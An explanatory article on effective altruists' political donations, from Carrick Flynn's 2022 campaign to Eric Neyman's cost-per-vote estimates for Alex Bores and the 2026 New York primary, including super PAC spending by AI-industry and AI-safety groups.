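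One retrospective argued that experienced candidates could survive an association with Bankman-Fried. He had supported several other Democrats that year, usually with $1 million or $2 million each, and opponents attacked them over crypto too, with little success. These candidates had longer political records than Flynn, but some were also likely to win without Bankman-Fried's help. Lucy McBath of Georgia, for example, was already in Congress. Their victories could therefore reflect their experience, Bankman-Fried's choice of strong candidates, or the much smaller sums he spent on them.

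### What donors could have asked

Some critics focused on how the movement had decided to support Flynn more than on why he lost. Prominent effective altruists announced their $5,800 donations within a day of the appeal, before anyone had published a careful estimate of how much a gift would raise his chances. One of them had spoken to two campaign staff and read about the district, but later said he had made no such estimate. He might not have given if he had known a super PAC would spend millions. Another donor regretted his gift because he thought even more advertising might have annoyed people.

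His regret assumes that donations to the campaign and spending by the super PAC were interchangeable. But a super PAC cannot pay a candidate's staff or free him from fundraising calls, so the early donations may still have helped in ways that Bankman-Fried's money could not. On April 27, less than three weeks before the primary, the campaign had $572,565 in the bank, about 60 percent of what it had raised by then. Some of that was probably general-election money it could not yet spend. Even so, the campaign was very unlikely to have been short of money when the final weeks' donations arrived.

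Late in the race, a prediction market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 percent chance each. Those odds could mean either that the result would be close or that nobody knew what would happen, but some supporters assumed the former and concluded that a small donation could decide the race. Suppose every margin between a 1,000-vote defeat and a 1,000-vote victory is equally likely. Ten extra votes then have a 10 in 2,000, or 1 in 200, chance of changing the winner. If the margins instead range from a 15,000-vote defeat to a 15,000-vote victory, the candidate still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but ten extra votes have only a 1 in 3,000 chance of changing the winner. There were few polls, and most voters in them had not settled on either candidate, so the wider range was the better guess for a race that Flynn went on to lose by 13,049 votes.

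The same arithmetic makes ASB's original estimate easier to judge. With the wider range of margins, raising Flynn's chance by 2 percentage points would take about 600 votes, so he would have to gain two to three votes for each hour he saved on fundraising. People who have run campaigns could have told donors whether that was realistic.

Defenders of the donations replied that one defeat is weak evidence against a bet that nobody expected to be safe. If Flynn had a 20 percent chance, he would lose four times out of five even if every donor had reasoned perfectly. One defender calculated that spending about $13 million for a 30 percent chance of winning the primary and an 80 percent chance of then winning in November came to roughly $50 million per expected seat, and said the people involved would probably make the same choice again. Another member of the community thought 30 percent was too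 high for a newcomer facing a state representative with the party's support. If the chance in the primary was 10 percent, the cost per expected seat rises to more than $160 million. Both figures assume that Flynn would have had no chance without the money.

### Bonica's study of early fundraising

After the election, forum members compared the result with a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica. Bonica found that the candidate who raises the most money in a contested primary usually wins, and that candidates who fall behind early are more likely to drop out in the first 90 days. Early money also brings support from professional political organisations. Bonica recognised that causation could run the other way, because donors may give to people who already look likely to win.

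One member put Flynn's share of the money at about 90 percent and used Bonica's graph to estimate that he should have had about an 85 percent chance of winning. A candidate with an 85 percent chance still loses about one time in seven, so the defeat does not refute the study. The larger problem with this estimate is that Flynn's share was that high only because of the super PAC money. By mid-April, Flynn's campaign had raised 60 percent more than Salinas's in itemised donations, or about 62 percent of their combined total. Another candidate, Cody Reynolds, put $2 million of his own money into his campaign, more than Flynn's campaign ever raised, and came third with 11 percent of the vote.

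Fundraising predicts victory partly because a candidate who attracts many donors usually has other kinds of support. By mid-April, Oregonians had provided 80 percent of Salinas's itemised donations but only 2.5 percent of Flynn's. His total therefore mostly reflected his standing among effective altruists and with one billionaire, not his standing in the district.

The study's findings about staying in the race fit Flynn best. He raised $430,000 in his first ten days and stayed in a crowded race to the end, finishing ahead of a state representative, a former county commissioner and two self-funded candidates. Some members concluded that donors should give many candidates with local roots enough money to get started, and avoid concentrating large sums on one race. Bonica's results are compatible with that strategy, but he did not test it, and the Oregon race cannot show how Flynn would have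 done with early donations alone.

### Whether effective altruists should seek office

A critic writing in mid-2022 went further, arguing that the movement should not try to hold elected office at all. He argued partly that Flynn's supporters had overestimated what a new member of Congress can do. Only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Republicans looked likely to win the House, as they later did, which would have put Flynn in the minority. Even if Democrats had kept the House, a minority of senators could have blocked most bills with a filibuster.

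He also returned to the worry from 2020 about taking sides. Only about 3 percent of effective altruists identified with the right, and most lived in places where only a Democrat could win. If the movement ran many candidates, it would in practice become a faction of the Democratic Party. The candidates' opponents would have a reason to attack effective altruism itself, and Republicans who might have supported a pandemic bill would become harder to recruit. He preferred what the economist Robin Hanson calls pulling the rope sideways, which means working on policies that neither party is fighting over and few people will resist. Effective altruists could do this by lobbying members of Congress or joining their staffs.

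The points about a new member's weakness are less persuasive than they seem. ASB had already written that Flynn would have little influence at first and most of it years later, and had put the chance of passing the pandemic plan at only 1 in 500. Counting sponsored bills also misses much of a member's work, because members can amend other people's bills in committee or add a provision to a larger package. The critic gave no probability of his own, so readers could not tell whether he thought 1 in 500 was slightly too high or a hundred times too high.

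Lobbying was a serious alternative, though nobody in the exchange showed that it works better. The local organiser thought Flynn's donors could have done more for pandemic preparedness by approaching Salinas. One reader asked her for evidence that lobbying achieves more than electing a sympathetic candidate. Supporters of the electoral approach answered that a member of Congress who already cares about pandemics does not need persuading, and that other politicians might take up the issue in the hope of similar funding. After the primary, Flynn gave Salinas the maximum $2,900. Greenough, who spoke to Salinas about pandemic legislation, reported that she would welcome advice from him and other experts.

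The objection about parties is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to a movement that runs many of its own candidates. The critic accepted that individuals might run for office or support campaigns. Donors can also back politicians in both parties who care about a particular risk, without asking them to be effective altruists. That would help keep the cause out of party disputes, although every gift would still help one party's candidate and go on the public record.

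Even before Flynn lost, another forum member had argued that the case for small political gifts also applied to candidates concerned about AI. He said large donors such as Open Philanthropy and FTX could pay for most promising work on long-term risks, but could not exceed the limit on gifts to a campaign. FTX collapsed that November, but the limit remained. In 2025 a forum post titled *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* set off another argument about whether small political gifts are worth making. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (Kaufman 2026), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer turned biosecurity researcher who had given to Flynn, traced his interest in such gifts to the 2021 post.

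## Estimating the value of a donation to Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced on October 20, 2025 that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. That day, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman (2025) asked readers who worry about AI to give Bores the legal maximum of $7,000. He gave numerical reasons, including an estimate of how much a donation would raise Bores's chances, which is the kind of estimate Flynn's critics had asked for. Neyman had written about political donations for several years, and Kaufman recalls that he was also putting together a working group to rank them by how much they would improve the long-term future.

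Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the few US bills aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. The version the legislature passed applied to developers who spend more than $100 million training a model. It required them to report safety incidents to the state and to write and follow a plan for preventing severe harm. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025.

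In New York, legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote, and technology companies were lobbying hard against this one. Neyman thought Bores had used up much of his standing with the leaders to get it a vote. He also liked that Bores had a master's degree in computer science and, after meeting him, thought him unusually honest. Neyman's main reservation was that Bores had worked for several years at the data company Palantir, though Bores says he left over its work for the immigration authorities. Unlike Flynn, Bores had already won elections in New York and passed a law on the subject his donors cared about. Kaufman was glad that voters had had a chance to judge him.

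### The price of a better chance of winning

The 12th district is so safely Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat. Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning. The favourite was Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly and a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Extra money could change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly, so Neyman estimated how likely a narrow defeat was and what it would cost to close the gap.

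He guessed that Lasher would get about 35 percent of the vote, Bores 25 percent, the city councilman Erik Bottcher 15 percent and everyone else 25 percent. He then simulated the election many times, letting the shares vary widely around those averages. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45 percent of the simulations. About 90,000 people usually vote in the primary, so 1,000 votes is about 1.1 percent of the vote. The chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes was therefore about 1.6 percent.

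A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. If every winning margin from 0 to 30 points is equally likely, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the margin is under one point. Suppose Bores then has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two and, if he is, an even chance of losing. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1 percent, that he loses by less than one point.

Neyman assumed that $300 of advertising would win Bores one extra vote. An extra $300,000 would then win 1,000 votes and raise his chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points, which works out at

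$300,000 ÷ 1.6 = $187,500 per percentage point

Neyman thought early money was worth more than this because it would help Bores win endorsements. Bottcher had raised $683,000 on his first day and got good headlines for it. Neyman therefore counted a dollar given on launch day as worth 2.5 dollars given in 2026, and a dollar given later in 2025 as worth two.

He also allowed for the chance that opponents would spend more in response to Bores's fundraising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had helped create Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million to fight AI regulation. Neyman supposed that if Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day, there was an 80 percent chance that the super PAC would have joined the race anyway and would spend $300,000 more, and a 5 percent chance that the extra million would draw it into the race, where it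 would spend about $2 million. He counted each super PAC dollar as a quarter as useful as a dollar donated early. The expected damage was therefore equivalent to losing $85,000 of early donations, or 8.5 percent of the million, which he rounded up to 10 percent.

Losing a tenth of a donation's effect raises the price by a ninth. For money given on launch day, the result is

$187,500 ÷ 2.5 × 10/9 ≈ $83,000 per percentage point

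and for money given later in 2025 it is about $104,000. Neyman rounded these to $85,000 and $105,000.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast in the primary | 90,000 | Turnout in recent primaries |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | Simulation based on guessed vote shares |
| Cost of one extra vote | $300 | A $100 rule of thumb, tripled for an expensive race in New York |
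| Value of early money | 2.5 times later money on launch day, 2 times afterwards | The low end of what political operatives told him |
| Effect lost to provoked opposition | 10% | Guesses about the super PAC's behaviour |

Only the turnout figure comes directly from data. Neyman said he had no good source for the $100 rule of thumb, which he took from experts' casual remarks and his own sense of what campaigns spend. The multiplier for early money matters almost as much, since without it a launch-day donation would do only 40 percent as much good. He used the low end of the range operatives gave because they have a reason to exaggerate the urgency of giving. Bonica's study of fundraising supports the general idea that early money attracts endorsements, but it does not show whether the right multiplier for Manhattan is 2.5 or 1.2.

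Bores could spend only half of a $7,000 gift on the primary, but Neyman recommended giving all of it. He thought that 50 to 60 percent of the value of an early donation came from making the campaign look strong, and the second $3,500 could do that without being spent. There was also an 80 percent chance that Bores would lose and have to return the second $3,500, so its expected cost was only $700. (One donor to an earlier losing candidate waited about nine months for such a refund.) On these figures, the whole $7,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by nearly 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500.

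### What a seat in Congress might be worth

At a constant $85,000 per percentage point, a certain victory would cost $8.5 million. Neyman used this figure to ask whether electing Bores would do more good than spending the same amount on something else, as Snyder-Beattie had done with Flynn's election and $50 million. Neyman did not claim that $8.5 million would guarantee a win, because later dollars achieve less than earlier ones.

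Neyman expected Bores to be the only member of Congress, or one of very few, who put AI safety first. Such a member might get $1 billion for AI safety into the annual budget, improve other members' AI bills, or sponsor a major safety law if a more sympathetic president took office in 2029. Neyman also estimated that Bores, if elected, would have a 4 percent chance of later becoming a senator, a 4 percent chance of joining the cabinet, a 2 percent chance of becoming a governor, and a 0.2 percent chance of becoming president. A victory over an industry super PAC could also encourage other legislators to regulate AI.

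He combined these benefits into an estimate of how far Bores's election would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 5 percent is Neyman's estimate of how much lower the probability of a catastrophe would be if the US government made wise decisions rather than unwise ones. The 10 percent is Congress's share of the government's influence over AI; most of the rest belongs to the president and the agencies. The 2 percent is how much better Congress would handle AI with Bores in it. For the multiplication to work, this has to mean that Bores would move Congress 2 percent of the way from unwise decisions to wise ones. Neyman doubled the result because he thought about half of Bores's influence would come from outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

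All four numbers are personal judgements, and no record of past elections could confirm them. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of its influence would be about 0.2 percent, a tenth of the share Neyman assigned to Bores. A specialist can have far more than an equal share on his own subject, especially if few colleagues have views about it. But the gain from electing Bores is only the difference between him and the Democrat who would otherwise win, and Neyman did not estimate what Lasher or Bottcher would do about AI.

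The doubling is also generous, given his forecasts of Bores's career. The chances of a cabinet post, a governorship or the presidency add up to about 6 percent. If those offices were Bores's only other routes to influence, reaching one would have to do about 16 times as much good as Bores's whole career in Congress to justify the doubling. Bores's effect on other politicians could account for some of the added value. Someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s should also give little weight to offices that Bores might reach in the 2040s.

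One reader doubted that Bores would be better than an ordinary Democrat. Bores had written that safety rules help innovation and had seemed to want the United States to win the race to build AI. The reader thought the best hope was a ban on developing the most advanced systems until people know how to make them safe. An ordinary Democrat might accept a ban if public opinion shifted, while Bores might have firmer reasons to oppose it. Another reader answered that rules can help innovation by preventing competing companies from taking risks that could ruin the whole industry, as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. This supports what Bores wrote but does not show how he would vote on a ban. For someone who thinks only a ban would help, the 2 percent could be zero or even negative, and the price of a vote would hardly matter.

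If Neyman's figures are right, the donation is an extremely cheap way to reduce existential risk. A commenter calculated that reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $4 million to $5 million, and had seen others call $100 million a good bet for the same reduction. Neyman thought the donation would also do more good than gifts to other causes even without counting future generations. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, reducing its probability by 1 in 5,000 would save 1.6 million lives on average, at about $5 each, compared with about $5,500 per life for bednets.

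The estimate would therefore have to be about 1,000 times too optimistic before bednets did better. Three guesses that were each ten times too high would be enough to produce that error. A donor who finds such errors plausible has little reason to treat the comparison as settled, though she might still think the donation worth the gamble.

### Other ways to spend $8.5 million on AI

Comparing Bores with other work on AI removes some of this uncertainty, because the size of the overall risk affects the value of both. Neyman thought that billionaires already funded the best technical safety research. He also estimated that, with Bores in Congress, the government would spend an average of $50 million more a year on such research, equivalent to a 5 percent chance each year of getting $1 billion into the budget. He expected the government to choose projects less well than the movement's grantmakers,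 but one year of the extra spending would be almost six times $8.5 million.

Neyman's closest comparison was with training people for AI policy jobs in the federal government. He made what he called a wild guess that each additional career would cost $500,000 to $1 million, assuming that somewhat more than a tenth of the people in a training fellowship would end up in such careers because of it. The $8.5 million would then pay for about ten careers. He thought that ten typical new policy staff would probably do substantially less good than Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. He did not know of a good way to fund more such careers at the time, so the comparison mainly gives a sense of scale.

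In December 2025 Neyman went further and rated a donation to Bores that month as about 25 times better than one to the Long-Term Future Fund. The figure fell to about 10 for donors who care only about preventing AI systems from taking over. The gap comes from his view of what makes the future valuable. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 75 percent, but the chance of an extremely good future after that at only 20 percent, and he thought that most of the value lay in the extremely good futures. The chance of reaching one is the product of the two:

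0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15

Raising the 20 percent by one point therefore does 3.75 times as much good as raising the 75 percent by one point. Neyman thought that competent and honest politicians would help raise the 20 percent, and that very few people in AI safety were working on it. Donors who think a takeover is much more likely, or who doubt that people could agree on what an extremely good future is, would give Bores less credit for helping to raise it.

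### Dickens's check and the evidence on the cost of a vote

Three weeks after the launch, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the election half of the model in *Epistemic Spot Check*. He kept Neyman's structure, which he considered very reasonable, but replaced most of the single numbers with ranges. For money given in 2025 after launch day, he thought there was a 50 percent chance that each percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000, or $3.6 million to $38 million for a whole victory. From Neyman's launch-day figures, Dickens inferred an equivalent range of $49,000 to $210,000 per point.

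Most of that spread comes from the cost of a vote. The top of Dickens's 50 percent interval for this one input was ten times the bottom. He called the multiplier for early money and the allowance for provoked opposition completely made up, but thought that neither could be wrong by as much. He suspected that 10 percent was too low for the opposition, although he had no evidence for a better figure. (He also thought, mistakenly, that super PACs cannot advertise for or against particular candidates.)

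Turnout is another possible source of error. Dickens accepted an estimate of 90,000 voters but noticed that only about 45,000 people had voted in the district's 2018 primary and 17,000 in 2016. New York has redrawn the district since then, so the older figures may be a poor guide to 2026. If turnout were half the estimate, a gap of 1,000 votes would be twice as large a share of the total, and each extra vote would be about twice as likely to decide the race.

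Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on the cost of a vote and found three papers. He concluded that $100 per vote was reasonable for an average race and about $300 for New York. The papers support these estimates less than they appear to.

His figure of $145 a vote comes from the economists Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi. *Votes or Money?*, their 2007 working paper, puts the cost at $100 to $400 depending on the district, and the average of $145 appears in the published version (2011). They inferred the price from the donations of interest groups, not from observing how voters responded to advertising. In their model, a group with many voters in a district can offer a politician votes instead of money. Dickens noted that the data came from elections between 1990 and 2000. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so $145 would be close to $300 today even before adjusting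 for New York. On the other hand, the study covered general elections, where votes are probably harder to win than in a primary.

The political scientist Alan Gerber tested campaign mail in five elections between 1999 and 2002 by randomly choosing which households or wards received it. Dickens took from this work that mailing 12 households gains one vote. At $3 a household, a vote would cost $36, which he found implausibly cheap. But according to J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the result comes from a single candidate, who sent mail attacking the incumbent in a Connecticut mayoral election. Mail for incumbents had no effect in three of the other four contests. In the fourth, a congressional primary, it raised the incumbent's margin by an average of 2.7 percent in the wards that received it. Both successes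 are mildly encouraging for Bores, who was not an incumbent and was running in a primary, but neither came from a crowded and expensive race in Manhattan.

Dickens described the third paper, *Money in Politics*, as a review of earlier research, but it also contains a new analysis of House elections from 2000 to 2018. Le, Onur and colleagues (2024) found that candidates who spent more were more likely to win, and that spending helped challengers more than incumbents. They studied the probability of winning rather than the cost per vote, so the result supports Neyman's assumption that spending helps a candidate, but not his figure of $300 per vote.

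Campaign spending may have more effect in primaries than in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that mail, calls and visits have no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a general election, where most voters already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman did find meaningful effects in primaries, where the candidates all belong to the same party. They also found that persuasion many months before a general election usually wears off, and expected that it might do so in primaries too. A campaign that raised money in October would therefore do better to save most of its advertising budget for the spring.

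Television may work better than mail. In *Campaign Finance*, a review of the field, Weschle (2023) reports clear effects from television advertising, especially in races that get little attention, but only small persuasive effects from mail, calls and visits. He also warns that simple comparisons of spending and votes are misleading, because strong candidates attract more money. Neyman based his $100 rule on primaries with little media coverage, but Bores's primary soon received a lot of it, so most voters would hear about the candidates without Bores's advertisements.

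Outside groups spent $945 for each vote Flynn received. He would have received some of those votes anyway, so each extra vote must have cost the groups more than that on average. A candidate's own advertising is cheaper, and the groups may have spent far beyond the point where more spending helped. Even so, a donor who joins a race already full of advertising should probably expect to pay well over $300 per extra vote.

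### The April revision

By April 2026, two months before the June 23 primary, Neyman had reached a similar conclusion. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (Neyman 2026) estimated that a $3,500 donation would win about five votes, compared with about 12 on his October figures, which raised the cost per vote from $300 to $700. Neyman cut his estimate of a donation's value by a factor of about 2.5 partly because Bores had raised more money than he expected and outside groups were spending much more, so another advertisement would change fewer minds. He had also become slightly more sceptical of campaign spending in general.

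But the race had stayed close, which made him about 1.5 times more confident that Bores would finish within 1,000 votes of winning. He now estimated that a $3,500 donation would raise Bores's chance of victory by a little over 0.01 percentage points. The same donation on launch day would have raised it by about 0.04 points, by his October figures.

Neyman had always expected most of this drop, because donations in 2026 would no longer help Bores win endorsements and so would be worth much less than donations on launch day. The last fundraising report before the primary covered the period up to March 31, so he now suggested giving only the $3,500 that Bores could spend on the primary. His October model implied a price of about $208,000 per percentage point for late money, and the April estimate implied a little under $350,000. The price of late money had therefore risen by up to two thirds,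 well within the uncertainty that Dickens had described.

Neyman's first version of the update obscured this by saying in a footnote that the new estimate was slightly larger than the original. A reader used Neyman's published figures to point out that, at $85,000 per percentage point, $3,500 would yield only about 0.04 points, so the new estimate was much smaller. Neyman explained that he had meant only that a close result now looked more likely, and he rewrote the footnote to list each change separately.

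Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent and thought a victory would do more good than he had supposed in October. The super PAC Leading the Future had made Bores its first target, and its attacks brought him national publicity and made AI a central issue in his campaign. Friends of Neyman's in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to support AI safety, in case the super PAC attacked them too. If Bores won, those members might be less afraid, and his Democratic colleagues would be more likely to treat him as an expert on AI. Neyman did not quantify these effects. He still considered a donation to Bores by far the best one available for making AI go well.

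Neyman's October comparison with policy careers looks weaker at the new price. By the same method, a whole victory would now cost more than $30 million, enough to pay for at least 35 careers instead of ten. If Bores would do ten times as much good as ten new policy staff, he would still do nearly three times as much as 35. If he would do only three times as much good as ten, the 35 would do slightly more than him, unless the benefits of a victory had also grown. Neyman gave no exact ratio in October, so it is unclear from his published figures which of these he would have expected.

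Donors could also give time. Neyman guessed that calling strangers or knocking on doors would win one vote for every five to ten hours of work, which made an hour worth $70 to $140 at $700 a vote. Talking to friends who lived in the district might win a vote an hour. One reader canvassing for the first time found that voters who stopped for a long talk often wanted to discuss New York disputes the reader knew little about. Another reported that about 90 percent of people were happy to talk about AI.

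### Knowing when a campaign has enough money

One reader asked Neyman why he had never said whether Bores's campaign now had enough money. The reader thought that people who publicly recommend a donation should also announce it if they later decide that more money would do little good. Otherwise donors may keep following an old recommendation without knowing whether the recommender still believes it or is staying silent to avoid embarrassing the candidate. The reader did not consider this an obligation, and thought that recommending a campaign without following up was still better than never writing about it.

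Neyman replied that Bores was still the best donation he knew of. His second choice was Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had written two AI safety bills and was running for Congress in San Francisco. Neyman did not say how much more in donations would change his view of Bores.

Neyman's published estimates suggest how he could have set a limit. In October 2025 he rated a donation to Wiener, who announced his campaign two days after Bores, as about 75 percent as good as a launch-day donation to Bores. If nothing else had changed, a one-third rise in the cost of helping Bores would have made the two donations equally good. By April, Neyman's estimate of the cost of gaining Bores one vote had more than doubled, although the closer race partly offset this and Wiener's votes may have become more expensive too. The ranking matters little to someone who can afford to give both men the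 maximum, but a donor with only $3,500 to spare needed updated estimates for both candidates.

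## The New York primary result and the role of large donors

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, while Wiener won his own race in November. With 87 percent of the New York votes counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35 percent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. The newspaper Our Town Downtown put Lasher at 39.1 percent and Bores at 34. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8 percent. If 90,000 people voted, as Neyman had assumed, Bores lost by 3,600 to 4,600 votes.

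Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race. Super PACs supporting Bores spent almost half of that, more than twice what Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, spent against him.

### Who paid for the advertising

Leading the Future attacked Bores through Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races. Think Big got most of its money from Leading the Future and spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which draws on FEC records. Think Big's advertisements criticised his work for Palantir and the support he received from rival super PACs. This strategy seems to follow the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio as a warning to other politicians not to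 oppose the industry.

Three super PACs spent about $19 million supporting Bores. The largest was Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network. Another, You Can Push Back, had only one known funder, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. He told the New York Times that Think Big's attacks disgusted him, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). The third, DREAM NYC, raised money from AI workers and from people with links to effective altruism.

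Lasher also had a large donor, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York who once employed him. Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC called Stand for New York, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

The June 4 figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles FEC filings on AI groups. The later figures come from Transformer and City & State.

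| Group | Aim | Spent by June 4 | Latest figure | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $4.2 million | Over $8 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $3.0 million | Over $13 million | Public First |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $1.9 million | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $0.6 million | $2.5 million | AI workers and other individuals |
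| Stand for New York | For Lasher | Not an AI group | $10 million | Michael Bloomberg |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | Not an AI group | Over $3 million | Other committees, including Somos PAC |

Most of the money for Bores came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent only $3.9 million by June 9, according to its FEC report, so it spent more than $9 million in the last two weeks. Think Big had already spent about $6.5 million by the same date, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

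Nuestro PAC, a group meant to mobilise Latino voters, is the hardest to classify. The race had no leading Latino candidate, and voters could not learn who had paid for the attacks on Lasher until after the election, as Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* pointed out. City & State noted that Somos PAC, one of Nuestro PAC's donors, had recently received a large gift from a fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The publication suggested that the dispute over AI might have motivated the spending, but the gift alone does not prove that.

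Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, the tracker listed $186,000 in 56 contributions from Anthropic employees and $73,800 in 30 contributions from Google employees. OpenAI employees had given $57,500, although their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores. Every gift was under the individual legal limit, and together they came to about 2 percent of what super PACs supporting him spent.

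Some individuals gave far more through a super PAC. By the end of March, DREAM NYC had raised about $400,000, including $290,000 from one Anthropic employee and $100,000 from an employee of the trading firm Jane Street, according to Transformer's page on the group. The Anthropic employee's donation was more than 41 times the $7,000 that the same person could give to Bores's campaign. The argument that the law gives small donors an unusual advantage therefore applies only to hard money, because the law doesn't limit how much a well-paid engineer or a billionaire can give to a super PAC.

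### What Anthropic's money could pay for

Many people described Bores as Anthropic's candidate. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group at the centre of the Public First network. Reuters (2026) reported that the money would back candidates who support regulation, and most other news organisations assumed the same.

Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. A spokesperson disclosed the condition only after a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic gave another $20 million on July 21, four weeks after the primary. Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal,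 state or local office.

The company's own money therefore could not pay for Jobs and Democracy PAC's advertisements about Bores, but money from Anthropic's employees and from Public First Action's other donors could. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, names Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei as one of Public First's funders. Public First Action generally does not have to name its donors, so voters could not see whose money had reached the super PAC through it. Anthropic also set up a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which may give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

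Even with the restriction, the company's gift may have helped Bores indirectly. If Anthropic paid for public education that another donor was about to fund, that donor's money became available for elections. Lawyers also usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) group to spend less than half its money on campaigning, so spending Anthropic's $20 million entirely on education would let Public First Action spend almost $20 million of other people's money on elections. Nobody outside the group knows whether either happened.

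Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given nothing since February, and other donors had provided three quarters of the total.

### Comparing the result with Neyman's estimate

In October 2025, Neyman expected Lasher to get about 35 percent of the vote and Bores 25 percent. Bores did about ten points better than that, and the gap between the two candidates was roughly half what Neyman had guessed. Bores benefited from a smaller field, because Erik Bottcher, who Neyman had expected to get 15 percent, was no longer running. But Bottcher's voters could just as easily have gone to Lasher.

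Neyman's case for donating depended on a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Bores lost by more, but Neyman's own model gave a 98.4 percent chance that the result would fall outside that narrow band. Imagine a sceptic who thought the true chance was ten times smaller, or 0.16 percent. The sceptic's model gave a 99.84 percent chance of falling outside the band. The result therefore shifts the odds between the two by a factor of only

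98.4 ÷ 99.84 ≈ 0.986

Someone who had considered both figures equally likely beforehand should now give Neyman's a 49.6 percent chance of being the better one. A single election can hardly test a probability this small. That would take a record of similar forecasts by the same person across many races.

The result says more about the price of a vote. At Neyman's original $300, the $19 million that super PACs spent supporting Bores would have won him

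$19,000,000 ÷ $300 ≈ 63,000 votes

If 90,000 people voted, Bores received about 31,500 votes, half the 63,000 that the money alone should have bought. At his share of the vote, he would have received 63,000 only if about 180,000 people had voted. Neyman's April price of $700 per vote is also too low. At that price, the money would have bought about 27,000 votes, leaving only 4,500 for Bores's record, his volunteers and his own campaign's advertising. Yet an independent poll in April, before most of the money arrived, had him just nine points behind.

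Neyman's estimate of $300 a vote was for a few extra gifts to a campaign, though, and Neyman never applied it to $19 million of super PAC advertising. Super PACs often pay three to ten times as much as candidates for the same airtime shortly before a primary. The $19 million may therefore have bought only as much advertising as Bores's campaign could have bought for $1.9 million to $6.3 million. At $300 a vote, that would be about 6,300 to 21,000 votes. The lower end is believable, so expensive airtime could explain much of the discrepancy even if Neyman's estimate was right for money spent by a campaign.

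The timing suggests that returns also fell as the spending grew. Polls in May put the candidates within four points, and a few had Bores ahead. After June 4 his supporters' super PACs spent roughly another $13 million, and he still lost by four or five points. Part of that money must have only offset the other side's spending, since Think Big roughly doubled its own in the same weeks and Bloomberg was paying for Lasher's advertisements. But voters who have seen dozens of advertisements about the two candidates probably learn little from the next one. At $700 a vote, closing a gap of 3,600 votes would have cost about $2.5 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent far more than that in the final fortnight without closing it.

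None of this tests Neyman's claim that early gifts were worth more because they won Bores endorsements. Bores's launch-day donors gave eight months before the heavy advertising began, without knowing how much there would be. Neyman had supposed that Leading the Future might spend about $2 million if it joined the race, but it spent four times that. Neyman's October model also left out $19 million from super PACs that supported Bores. Some of Carrick Flynn's donors might have kept their money if they had known about Bankman-Fried's, and a donor to Bores could reasonably say the same about the outside spending in this race.

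### Explanations of the defeat

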